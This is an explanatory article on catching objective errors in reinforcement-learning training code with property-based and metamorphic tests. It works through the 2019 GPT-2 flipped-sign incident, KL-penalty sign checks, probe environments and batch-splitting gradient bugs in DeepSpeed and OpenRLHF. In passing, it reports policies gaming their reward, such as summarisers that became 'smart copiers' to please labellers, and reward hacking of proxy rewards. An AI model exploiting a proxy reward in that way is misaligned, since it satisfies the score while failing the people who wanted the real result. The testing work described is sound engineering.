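# Can property-based and metamorphic testing catch errors in the training objective of reinforcement learning code?

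## The training objective and the two kinds of test

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, giving each attempt a numerical score, and adjusting the program so that later attempts score higher. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text. The model writes responses to prompts, something scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier, a program that, for example, checks a mathematical answer or runs unit tests on code. Wolfe points out in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that the rest of the procedure is much the same.

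Reinforcement learning code can run to the end without an error message and still optimise something other than what its designers intended, for example because a minus sign is missing or one term of the formula is ten times too large. Such a fault is an objective specification error. Property-based testing and metamorphic testing are two methods for testing programs whose correct output nobody can write down beforehand. How well they catch objective specification errors depends on what the training code computes.

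### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. In the last stage, the language model is usually called the policy, written π, because the mathematics treats it as a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy, ρ, is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage began.

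Take a single step with small numbers. The policy receives a prompt and samples two responses, A and B. The reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.4. Next the code measures how far the policy has drifted on each response, by taking the logarithm of the probability under π divided by the probability under ρ. Suppose this log-ratio is 3 for A and 1 for B. (A log-ratio of 3 means that the policy is about twenty times as likely as the reference policy to write A.) The code multiplies each log-ratio by a coefficient β, here 0.1, and subtracts the product from the score, which leaves 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on this penalised reward:

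R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The code needs a baseline to distinguish good responses from average ones. Here the baseline is the mean of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5. Subtracting it gives A an advantage of +0.2 and B −0.2. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, also computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt, while other algorithms get their baselines in other ways. The sign of the advantage determines whether the step makes a response more or less likely.

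Finally, the code computes the loss, with a minus sign because optimisers minimise and the designers want to maximise reward. The loss is −(0.2 log π(A) − 0.2 log π(B)), apart from an averaging factor and some refinements. The optimiser changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, which makes A more likely and B less likely. The process then repeats with new prompts and new samples.

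Suppose someone sets β to 0.5 by mistake. The penalised rewards become −0.5 for A and −0.1 for B, so the advantages swap signs, and the same code now pushes the policy towards B without crashing.

Over many steps the procedure aims to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy samples for it, r is the score, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given increase in KL. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to preserve variety in the output and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style-writing tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, because the human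 judges rated style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues note in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) that RLHF has traditionally subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, as in the example, while GRPO made it common to put the penalty directly into the loss. Some recent projects omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A missing KL term may therefore be deliberate rather than a bug, depending on the codebase.

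### Three places for a fault

Between what the designers want and what the optimiser does there are three gaps.

The code may not match the written formula. In lecture slides that accompany his book, Lambert says the hardest bugs are of this kind. They are silent implementation mistakes such as wrong masking (counting tokens that should be skipped, or skipping tokens that should be counted), stale caches and mismatched array shapes.

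The written formula may differ from the intended one. The paper by Ziegler and colleagues contains a small and apparently harmless example. It prints the reward model's loss as the average log-probability of the response that the human chose, with no minus sign. Minimising this loss as printed would teach the reward model to score preferred responses low. People preferred the fine-tuned policy to the untuned model 86% of the time on the style tasks, so the working code presumably had the sign right, and a test derived from the printed equation would have rejected it.

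The learned reward may also depart from human judgement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* uses separate symbols for the true reward, which nobody can access, and the proxy used in training. In the 2019 experiments, the summarisation policies became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article. The hired labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, and the researchers suggest that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. When choosing among four options, the researchers agreed with the labellers 46% of the time on one summarisation dataset and 38% on sentiment. They agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. So even a reward model that reproduced its labels perfectly could have missed what the researchers cared about.

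Only the first gap can be tested without knowing more about what anyone wanted, because there the formula is the standard. If the formula is wrong, code that implements it correctly will pass every test derived from it. To catch the mistake, someone has to write down part of the intention separately. For a learned reward, this means supplying human judgements, or pairs of responses whose ranking is beyond dispute.

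I think tests can partly close the second gap for any reward-maximising objective, because some intentions are so general that hardly anyone would dispute them. For example, raising the score of one response, with everything else fixed, should never lower that response's advantage. An engineer can write down this property without knowing what the reward measures, and testing it would expose a reversed sign in either the code or the formula.

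### The oracle problem

A test needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which is called a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a piece of observed behaviour. The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some behaviour. An oracle is easy to find for a sorting routine but harder to find for a training run, because nobody knows in advance which weights a correct run should end with or which responses the finished model should give.

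Crashes, trusted earlier runs and reward curves are all weak oracles. Objective specification errors do not cause crashes. An earlier run is a poor standard because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy. The reward curve may be the worst guide. In the same experiments, letting the policy move further from its starting point raised the reward but made the text less natural, so a run that had lost its KL penalty through a bug could show a better curve than a correct one.

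Machine learning testers have long known about the oracle problem, but few had worked on reinforcement learning by 2019. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) collected 144 papers, of which around 120 dealt with supervised learning and one with reinforcement learning.

A training run consists of small functions, and an engineer can call the advantage or loss function on a few invented numbers in a fraction of a second. Working out the right output for arbitrary numbers by hand may still be tedious, but it is often easy to make general statements about it.

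### Property-based testing

Property-based testing checks a general statement about a program on many automatically generated inputs. The method became popular through QuickCheck, a tool that Claessen and Hughes (2000) built for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a property, which is a function that should return "true" for every valid input. Where necessary, the tester also writes a generator, which produces random inputs of the right kind. QuickCheck then runs the property on 100 generated inputs.

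Claessen and Hughes's first example is a function that reverses a list. Joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. When they deliberately miswrote this law by keeping the original order, QuickCheck printed the lists [2] and [−2, 1] as a counterexample after one test.

Counterexamples from random data are often much bigger than that and hard to read. Andy Gill, an early user, extended QuickCheck to look for a smaller failing input after finding one, which is now called shrinking. With the faulty law above, shrinking might produce [0] and [1]. It could not produce [0] and [0], because the law holds when the two elements are equal. Hypothesis, the main property-based testing library for Python, has shrinking built in. Hatfield-Dodds (2019), one of its maintainers, explains that the user describes valid inputs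 and writes a test that should pass for all of them, and the engine generates cases, runs them and usually reports a minimal failure.

The choice of property matters because incorrect code can satisfy a correct property. For example, reversing a list twice should give back the original. This is easy to test, but a function that returns the list unchanged also passes.

The choice of generator also matters. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an element into a sorted list, and 43% of their random cases were insertions into an empty list. In a larger exercise, more than 95% of the cases that counted were trivial, until they wrote a better generator that reduced the share to 20–25%. In the training step, a case is trivial if the generator gives A and B equal penalised rewards, because both advantages are then zero and the loss is the same whether or not someone has flipped its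 sign.

A property can also fail when the program is correct. In that larger exercise, Claessen and Hughes found no errors in the program and several in their own specification. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) met the same problem on a larger scale in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*. They had an AI agent read 100 Python packages, work out properties from the code and documentation, and test them with Hypothesis. They then reviewed by hand a sample of 50 of the higher-scoring bug reports and found that 56% described valid bugs. One valid bug was in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, where a random-number function that should never return negative values sometimes did because it lost numerical precision. Another report concerned a function that computes the date of Easter and did not always return a Sunday. Its maintainers replied that this was intended because the function supports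 different calendars, which testing with more random inputs could not have shown.

### Metamorphic testing

A metamorphic relation states how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the idea for programs without a practical oracle. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a path is the shortest. But if the links work in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program once in each direction and compare the two distances without knowing the true one.

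Chen and colleagues planted an error in a shortest-path program so that, when it found a new route to a point, it overwrote the recorded distance instead of keeping the shorter of the two. On a small network, the faulty program returned a plausible 34 for the distance from c to a. Swapping the endpoints exposed the error, as did splitting the trip at b, an intermediate point on the reported path, and adding the distances for the two legs.

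A program that finds the right path but doubles every distance passes both of these tests. Swapping the endpoints gives the same doubled distance, and the two legs still add up to the doubled total. Another relation from the same paper does catch the error. The tester asks the program for the distance between the path's second and second-to-last points, adds the lengths of the first and last links from the network data, and compares the sum with the original answer. They don't match, because the program never doubled those two lengths. Similarly, a relation that compares the outputs of training-loss code only with each other can miss a constant factor in the loss.

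The two methods combine easily. A metamorphic relation is a property that involves more than one run, and a tool such as Hypothesis can generate the starting inputs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) uses metamorphic relations to test whether agents that have already learned to play Pac-Man and act well in one situation also act well in its mirror image. This tests the finished policy, whereas finding a fault in the objective calls for relations on the code that computes rewards, advantages and losses.

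Engineers use mutation testing to measure how good a set of tests is. They plant small bugs in a program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and calculate the share of those bugs that make at least one test fail.

### Checks on random quantities

Exact comparisons make no sense for the many random quantities that training code computes. The KL divergence, for example, is an average over every response the policy could write. There are far too many to list, so the code estimates the divergence from samples. A test that the estimate is never negative would fail correct code, even though the divergence itself is never negative, because the log-ratio of a single sampled response is negative whenever the reference policy gives that response a higher probability than the policy does.

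The usual remedy is a tolerance, and a wider one raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose a quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and a test averages 10,000 samples of it. The average will typically be off by about 0.01. If the test allows an error of 0.03, correct code fails about once in 370 runs, and a suite of 100 independent checks would raise a false alarm in roughly one run out of four. The same test would miss a fault that shifts the average by 0.01 about 98% of the time. Halving the tolerance without extra false alarms takes four times as many samples. Fixing the random seed makes the test repeatable, but it then checks the same draw on every run.

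Sometimes an engineer can remove the randomness by shrinking the problem. A toy policy that generates three tokens from a vocabulary of two has only eight possible responses, so a test can compute the exact average over all eight. Shah and colleagues took a similar approach when they studied KL estimators on binary sequences, for which they could calculate the true divergence and its gradient. The test still needs a small tolerance for rounding error because, as Claessen and Hughes remark, floating-point addition is not associative, unlike integer addition. A toy this small also will not reproduce faults that appear only when responses differ greatly in length or when the work is spread over many processors.

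## The flipped reward sign in OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 training

Ziegler and colleagues describe an objective specification error from their GPT-2 experiments in a short passage headed "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior". One of their tasks was to continue an excerpt from a book in a positive and happy way. A refactor, meant to reorganise the code without changing what it did, flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The resulting model wrote natural English with negative sentiment, and it quickly began producing only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the prompt.

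The labelling instructions explain why the output was sexually explicit. OpenAI had told its labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, and not to choose them even if they were cheerful. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, so explicit ones should almost always have lost. The reward model would therefore have learned to give them very low scores, which the flipped sign turned into very high ones.

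The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the incident in almost the same words. Both accounts suggest that any labeller should be able to halt a training run that is going wrong, an idea modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the assembly line.

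### Four possible objectives

The code was supposed to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The sign of either term, or of both, can be wrong, so the optimiser might have been maximising any of four objectives.

With both signs right, the objective is r − β KL. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that maximises it:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

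This multiplies each probability under the reference policy ρ by a factor that grows with the reward. Gibberish has a tiny probability under ρ, so it stays improbable unless its reward is very large. The policy therefore writes text that is both good and fluent.

If only the reward's sign is flipped, the objective becomes −r − β KL and the factor becomes exp(−r/β). This factor still multiplies ρ, so the text remains fluent, but the lowest-scoring fluent text gains the most probability.

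If only the penalty is reversed, the objective is r + β KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language. The average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the objective is maximized by a policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt. For a policy that always writes y, the KL divergence is −log ρ(y). The optimal response is therefore the one with the largest r(y) − β log ρ(y), which is high-scoring text that the reference policy would almost never write.

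Leaving out the KL penalty was enough to produce something like this. In one experiment, the researchers trained without it and used an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human labels. The policy responded to quite different prompts with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score of its responses corresponded to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment. Rewarding the policy for departing from ordinary language should, if anything, make this worse.

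Finally, reversing both signs gives −r + β KL. This objective again rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language, and now also for getting low scores, so the output is gibberish that the reward model rates badly.

The model reportedly produced fluent text of the kind that labellers were told to reject, which fits an objective of −r − β KL, where r is the reward model's score. But the paper says that the bug flipped the reward and "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty", which sounds like −r + β KL. That objective would have produced gibberish. The paper also says that flipping the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text. This is wrong if "reward" means r, because an intact KL penalty would keep the text fluent.

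Both statements make sense if "reward" means the whole penalised reward, R = r − β log(π/ρ). Flipping R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which leads to gibberish, as the paper says. Also flipping the penalty inside R restores the penalty's correct sign, leaving only the score r reversed. Neither of OpenAI's accounts shows the code change, so this is an inference, though the wording and behaviour both support it.

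A video script posted in 2024 by Writer, a pseudonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar guess. It notes that OpenAI never revealed the exact details, and suggests that one deleted minus sign affected both the KL term and the combined reward. A hypothetical helper function shows how this could happen:

```
def negate(x):
    return x                     # should be -x

R    = r + negate(beta * log_ratio)
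loss = negate(advantage(R) * log_prob)
```

In the worked example from the previous section, responses A and B had scores of 1.0 and 0.4 and log-ratios of 3 and 1, with β at 0.1. Correct code gives A an advantage of +0.2 and makes it more likely. With the broken helper, the penalised rewards become 1.3 and 0.5, so A's advantage rises to +0.4. Because the loss is also missing its minus sign, the optimiser makes A less likely, with a push twice as large as the correct one. The net effect is to maximise −r − β KL.

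OpenAI released training code with the paper. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reimplementation that very closely matched the released code's learning curves on the style tasks. The released code presumably has the correct signs, so readers can learn little from it about the version with the bug.

### Statistics that a flipped sign leaves alone

Some natural sanity checks would not have caught the flipped sign. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Multiplying every score by −1 changes neither the mean nor the variance, so a test of the normalisation would pass either way.

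The KL divergence may have looked normal as well. For their main sentiment models, the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats (units of KL based on natural logarithms). The code raised β by up to 2% at a time when the divergence was above target and lowered it when the divergence was below. This controller works equally well for −r − β KL and for the intended objective. If the faulty run used it, the KL curve would have settled near the target. If the penalty had been reversed, each increase in β would have pushed the policy further from the original model, and the curve would have kept rising.

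A plot of the reward could have exposed the error only if it showed the reward model's raw score, which would have fallen throughout the run. The quantity that the optimiser was maximising would have risen, so a plot of that alone would have made the run look successful.

### Three sign checks

A relative check requires the reward and the penalty to enter with opposite signs. It needs only the function that combines them. PyTorch's torchtune library has one, documented in PyTorch's *get_rewards_ppo*, which takes the reward model's scores, the log-probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, and the KL coefficient. The test raises the score, then separately raises the policy's log-probability, and compares the two effects:

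```
for random score, logp, ref_logp, and beta, d > 0:
    base      = total_reward(score,     logp,     ref_logp, beta)
    by_score  = total_reward(score + d, logp,     ref_logp, beta) - base
    by_drift  = total_reward(score,     logp + d, ref_logp, beta) - base
    assert by_score * by_drift < 0
```

For correct code the two effects are d and −βd, so their product is negative.

The worked example in Hugging Face's post would fail this test as printed. After an update, the log-ratios of three tokens are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, which add up to 0.261. The example multiplies them by β and adds the results to a score of 0.4, but the formula subtracts them. With β at 0.15, the starting value in the post, the example gives a total of 0.439 and the formula gives 0.361. The wrong sign turns the penalty into a bonus, but a reader would not notice this from the total alone. Since the reimplementation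 reproduced OpenAI's curves, the error is probably in the explanation and not in the code that ran.

An anchored check, or absolute check, compares the code with an answer that the tester knows to be right. Raising one response's reward must raise its probability after an update. This test has to run the whole training step, because the minus sign in the loss lies outside the reward function. It can use a toy policy that has only two possible responses:

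```
for random score s and d > 0:
    # both runs start from the same fresh policy, A and B at 50%
    p_equal  = prob(A) after train_step(scores = {A: s,     B: s})
    p_raised = prob(A) after train_step(scores = {A: s + d, B: s})
    assert p_raised > p_equal
```

The first run gives both responses equal scores because OpenAI's code, as Hugging Face describes it, "whitens" advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. With one sample of each response, the higher advantage always becomes +1 and the lower −1, whatever the gap between them. If A started ahead and the test increased its lead, the whitened advantages would not change, and correct code would fail. The generator should also keep d well above the rounding error of s, or the two runs may receive identical scores.

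The third check is to train the two-response policy until it converges and examine its final probabilities. If A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, β is 0.5, and the reference policy chooses each response half the time, the formula for the best policy gives A a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

```
policy = copy(reference)             # A and B at 50%
repeat 200 times:
    train_step(policy, reference, scores = {A: 1, B: 0}, beta = 0.5)
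assert 0.86 < prob(A) < 0.90
```

With only two responses, the code can compute the exact gradient instead of sampling, and 200 plain gradient steps on the policy's log-odds at a learning rate of 1 are plenty. Code that whitens advantages takes steps of nearly constant size, so it keeps oscillating around 0.88 and needs a smaller learning rate.

The three checks give different verdicts on the four objectives:

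| Objective | Text it produces | Relative check | Anchored reward check | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r − β KL (intended) | good and fluent | pass | pass | 0.88 |
| −r − β KL (inferred for 2019) | bad and fluent | fail | fail | 0.12 |
| r + β KL | high-scoring gibberish | fail | pass | above 0.99 |
| −r + β KL | low-scoring gibberish | pass | fail | below 0.01 |

The relative check passes −r + β KL because multiplying the whole objective by −1 reverses both effects, so they remain opposite for every input, however many random inputs are tried. Any test that checks only whether two terms agree in sign will miss this error, just as comparing distances with one another can't reveal that a program has doubled them all. At least one test has to include a fact from outside the code, such as that A is better than B and should become more likely.

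If the inference about 2019 is right, the relative check would have caught that bug. It misses a fault that leads to gibberish, which anyone reading a few samples would notice, though perhaps only after paying for the run.

The anchored reward check also has a gap, because it passes r + β KL. The policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero and the sign of the penalty doesn't affect the first update. A second anchored check can cover the penalty by starting the policy at 80% A, keeping the reference policy at 50%, and giving both responses the same score. One update should then make A less likely, but with a reversed penalty it makes A more likely. Together, the two anchored checks distinguish all four objectives without any relative check.

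So does the toy training run, provided that the test checks the actual probability. If it checks only whether A ends up more probable than B, r + β KL passes. Checking the probability can also catch errors other than wrong signs. For example, if the code halved β by mistake, A would end up with a probability of 0.98.

### When the penalty moves or disappears

The relative check requires a KL penalty. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practice has moved from an adjustable β back to a small fixed one, and many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. In those recipes, only an anchored check can detect a flipped reward. The error also won't necessarily produce gibberish. A policy trained on a reversed verifier could fail at mathematics problems and still write readable text, because there are many fluent ways to get a problem wrong.

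Moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, as GRPO implementations did, risks a sign error. The term has a minus sign in the reward, because the designers want less of it, and a plus sign in the loss, which the optimiser minimises, so an engineer who moves it has to change its sign. Even with the right sign, the moved term can have the wrong gradient, which is a separate fault. Variable names don't always make the convention clear, since a number called `kl_reward` might already include the minus sign or might still need one. Separate types for rewards and costs could prevent some of this confusion.

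Once the penalty is in the loss instead of the reward function, the relative check has to test the loss or its gradient. The anchored checks and the toy training run need no changes, because they measure only the effect on the policy.

### Probe environments

Practitioners already debug reinforcement learning code on tiny tasks with known answers, which they call probe environments. An environment responds to the model's actions and gives rewards. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to an open-source training library, recommends probe environments for locating errors and confirming that an algorithm learns correctly, and refers readers to Andy Jones's blog post on debugging. The checklist in PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* starts by recommending that users try their implementation on a few toy problems whose best possible return is known, because this will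 reveal any extreme bugs.

The simplest probe in AgileRL's *Probe Environments* has one situation, one action and a constant reward of 1. Many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy to predict future reward, and here the correct prediction is 1. If the prediction settles at −1, the reward changed sign before it reached that network. But the code lists no correct policy for this probe, and with only one action there is no behaviour to learn, so a flipped sign in the policy's own loss would have no visible effect.

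AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* describes four probes for language models, in order of difficulty:

- The prompt is always "11" and the correct answer is always "3".
- The prompt is a single digit from 1 to 3, and the correct answer is the next one, with 3 going back to 1.
- The prompt has two digits, and the answer depends on their sum.
- The model moves left or right along a line of four positions, with at most five turns and a cost of 0.1 per step. It is told the target only once, at the start.

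The order of the probes helps locate a fault. If the model learns to answer "3" to a fixed prompt but can't learn answers that depend on the prompt, the sign of the update is probably right. More likely, the code pairs rewards with the wrong prompts or never passes the prompt to the model. If the reward is reversed, the model fails the first probe because it learns to write anything except "3".

A reversed penalty may well pass all four if the test only counts correct answers, because r + β KL still favours the correct digit when the reward is large enough. The two-response run avoids this because its result is compared with a specific predicted probability. In the navigation probe, a model that gains 0.1 per step instead of losing 0.1 might still reach the target, only later, so the test should count moves as well as successes.

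Probe environments also exercise much more code than a test of one function, since they run sampling, tokenisation (splitting text into the units that the model reads), the advantage calculation, the loss and the optimiser together. However, they are slower and their results are random, and a failure may come from a badly chosen learning rate rather than a bug. It is sensible to run the sign checks on every code change and the probes less often, for instance before an expensive training run.

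### Signs that these tests do not reach

A test can contain the same fault as the code it checks. If an engineer tests the loss from the hypothetical example above by computing the expected value as `negate(advantage * log_prob)`, the test and the code call the same broken helper and get the same wrong number, so the test passes. The engineer can avoid this by writing the expected result by hand, either as the literal −0.2 or as the requirement that A become more likely. The risk is greatest during a refactor, when engineers tend to update tests and code together.

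Probe environments supply their own rewards, so they can bypass the faulty code. If the 2019 bug was in the code that read scores from the reward model, a probe that never called this code would have passed. A test can cover this code by replacing the reward model with a fake one that returns fixed outputs and keeping the production code downstream.

Ziegler and colleagues' pipeline also had a rule that a test could have used as an anchor. Continuations without a full stop in the right range of tokens received a fixed reward of −1, while the average score on the reference policy's text was 0. Training should therefore have made such continuations rarer, which a test can check without anyone judging the quality of the writing. The check would miss a flip that happened before the code applied the rule.

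The reward model's loss, further upstream, also depends on a sign. The paper's printed formula for this loss is missing a minus sign. If the working code had also lacked it, the policy would have learned to produce bad but fluent text, as in the incident. Every check in the table would still have passed, because they all take the reward model's scores as given.

The reward may be poor even when every sign is correct. The policy that produced "These These These sound flowed" was correctly maximising its score. So was a more sensible model that the researchers trained using the sentiment classifier and the KL penalty. Labellers preferred a model trained on human choices to this one in 77% of comparisons.

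People who read the output can catch some errors that sign checks miss, which is the argument for OpenAI's proposed Andon cord. The proposal implies that labellers were seeing the faulty model's text while it trained. Their judgements could not have corrected the run, because more labels would only have made the reward model better at identifying the worst text, which the policy was being trained to produce. But the same judgements could have triggered an automatic stop. In runs that collected labels during training, Ziegler and colleagues regularly mixed samples from the current policy with samples from the original model and recorded how often the current policy won. If the two were equally good, the current policy would lose twenty comparisons in a row about once in a million times. According to OpenAI, labels took about 30 minutes to come back, so such an alarm could have gone off while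 the researchers slept.

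## Loss scaling errors in DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF

A flipped sign in the loss trains the model in the wrong direction, and anyone who reads its output will eventually notice. A wrong scale is harder to spot because the model still improves, but less than it should or with too much weight on some examples. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two such errors in widely used training code and showed that they had distorted several published comparisons.

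The affected runs used supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers), not reinforcement learning. But developers use the same frameworks for both. DeepSpeed is a library that spreads training over many GPUs, and OpenRLHF is an RLHF framework that can run on top of it. Reinforcement learning code averages a loss over tokens and adds up gradients in the same way, so it can contain the same errors.

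### Two bugs and what they cost

When a batch of examples is too large for a GPU's memory, the code splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before the optimiser changes the weights. DeepSpeed can save more memory by running the optimiser on the CPU, which is called offloading. With offloading on, the GPU added up the gradients correctly, but the code copied the total to the CPU only once per batch, after the first micro-batch. With four equal micro-batches, the model would have learned from only a quarter of its examples.

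DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced this bug in September 2024. The patch corrected a counter that numbered the micro-batches from 1 in the first step and from 0 in every later one, but it also changed the condition for copying gradients incorrectly. A commenter on that patch pointed out the mistake, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, which Limozin later contributed.

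The second bug was in OpenRLHF. The loss should be an average over all the tokens in the batch that the model is learning to produce. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results, so a micro-batch with few tokens counted as much as one with many. The same error occurred when several GPUs each averaged their own share of the batch.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They repaired the bugs separately and together, ran each version three times, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks:

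| Code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF as found | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Offloaded optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, an independent framework | 53.8 |

The optimiser bug accounts for most of the lost performance. Fixing the averaging gained 0.6 to 0.8 points, not much more than the spread between runs, though it also made the loss curve steadier.

Several research groups had proposed mixing imitation and reinforcement learning in one stage, and reported better results than the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They ran their own methods in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, but at least some of the fine-tuned baselines came from the faulty code. The optimiser bug therefore lowered those baselines' scores but not the scores of the mixed methods. With correct code, the usual sequence averaged 57.0 on mathematics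 benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best published mixed method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5 respectively.

The bugs do not explain every weak baseline. One group had used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues ran correct code with those settings, it averaged 48.3, the same as the buggy code with good settings. A benchmark score is therefore a poor test oracle for this kind of fault, because a bad learning rate can also lower it.

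### Splitting a batch should not change the gradient

Both bugs break a simple metamorphic relation. For the same examples and weights, the gradient that the optimiser uses must not depend on how the code splits the batch.

If a batch has 2 tokens with a loss of 1 each and 8 tokens with a loss of 2 each, the average loss per token is (2 × 1 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 1.8. If the first 2 tokens form one micro-batch and the other 8 form another, the micro-batch averages are 1 and 2, and their mean is 1.5. In that mean, each token in the short micro-batch has four times the weight of a token in the long one.

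To see what happens to the gradient, suppose that the model has a single weight, currently 1, and that every token's loss is proportional to it. Each token's gradient then equals its loss. The table shows the gradient that reaches the optimiser for several ways of splitting the batch:

| Code | No split | 2 tokens, then 8 | 8 tokens, then 2 | 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
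| Mean of means | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| First micro-batch only | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

A test needs micro-batches of unequal length, because the mean of means is correct when they are equal, as the last column shows with five tokens in each. Limozin and colleagues suggest that the error came from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of equal length, so the mean of means is correct there too. The tokens also need different gradients, because any weighted average of identical gradients gives the right answer.

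A test that compares losses instead of gradients would miss the DeepSpeed bug, because the code computed the loss correctly for every micro-batch. In this example, it would have logged 1.8 while the optimiser received 0.2.

NVIDIA makes the relation a design rule for its reinforcement learning framework. *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains that training on a full batch must be equivalent to training on its parts. The framework first counts the tokens in the whole batch, then passes the total to the loss function, which divides by it. The page includes a short test with random losses and micro-batches of 10 and 6 tokens. The test would catch the mean-of-means error but not the DeepSpeed bug, because it never calls an optimiser.

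The averaging error has also occurred in a reinforcement learning loss, in another framework called SkyRL. A SkyRL developer proposed a fix in March 2026 in the pull request *Implement loss reduction via advantage normalization and fix token_mean reduction strategy* (justinvyu, 2026). The new code divides the loss by the token count of the whole batch. It also multiplies the loss by the number of parallel workers, because the software that combines the workers' gradients averages them and the new code needs their sum. An automated reviewer then found that the code also applied this multiplier to the logged loss, where nothing cancelled it. The gradient was correct but the reported loss was too large, the reverse of the DeepSpeed case.

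### Varying the hardware and the settings

The DeepSpeed bug appeared only with an offloaded optimiser, at least two micro-batches, and stage 1 or 2 of ZeRO, DeepSpeed's scheme for dividing the optimiser's data among GPUs. A test that ran random batches with default settings on one machine could have passed every time, so the test generator has to choose settings as well as data.

Two more DeepSpeed bugs occurred only under narrow conditions. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes one that kept only the last gradient instead of the first. It occurred only with offloading, when a user computed several gradients per step but told DeepSpeed to expect one. The patch includes a test that offloaded training matches training without offloading, and another to guard against the earlier bug returning.

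The other bug appeared only with two or more GPUs. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* explains that the GPUs averaged their gradients before the code had added the last micro-batch, so each GPU used only its own gradient for that micro-batch. With W GPUs and n micro-batches, the bias is (W − 1)/W × 1/n of the gradient, or one eighth for two GPUs and four micro-batches. The developer split the same batches of 64 examples in two ways and got training losses of 6.896 and 6.999 after ten steps. Without DeepSpeed, the same comparison gave 6.9035 and 6.9037. This comparison applies the batch-splitting relation to a whole run, but the patch added no new tests to DeepSpeed's test suite.

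A test of the relation could look like this:

```
for random batch with responses of different lengths:
    for random settings (micro-batch size, number of GPUs,
                         ZeRO stage, offloading, precision):
        g     = gradient_used_by_optimizer(batch, settings)
        g_ref = gradient_used_by_optimizer(batch, one micro-batch,
                    one GPU, no ZeRO, no offloading, full precision)
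        assert norm(g - g_ref) <= tolerance * norm(g_ref)
```

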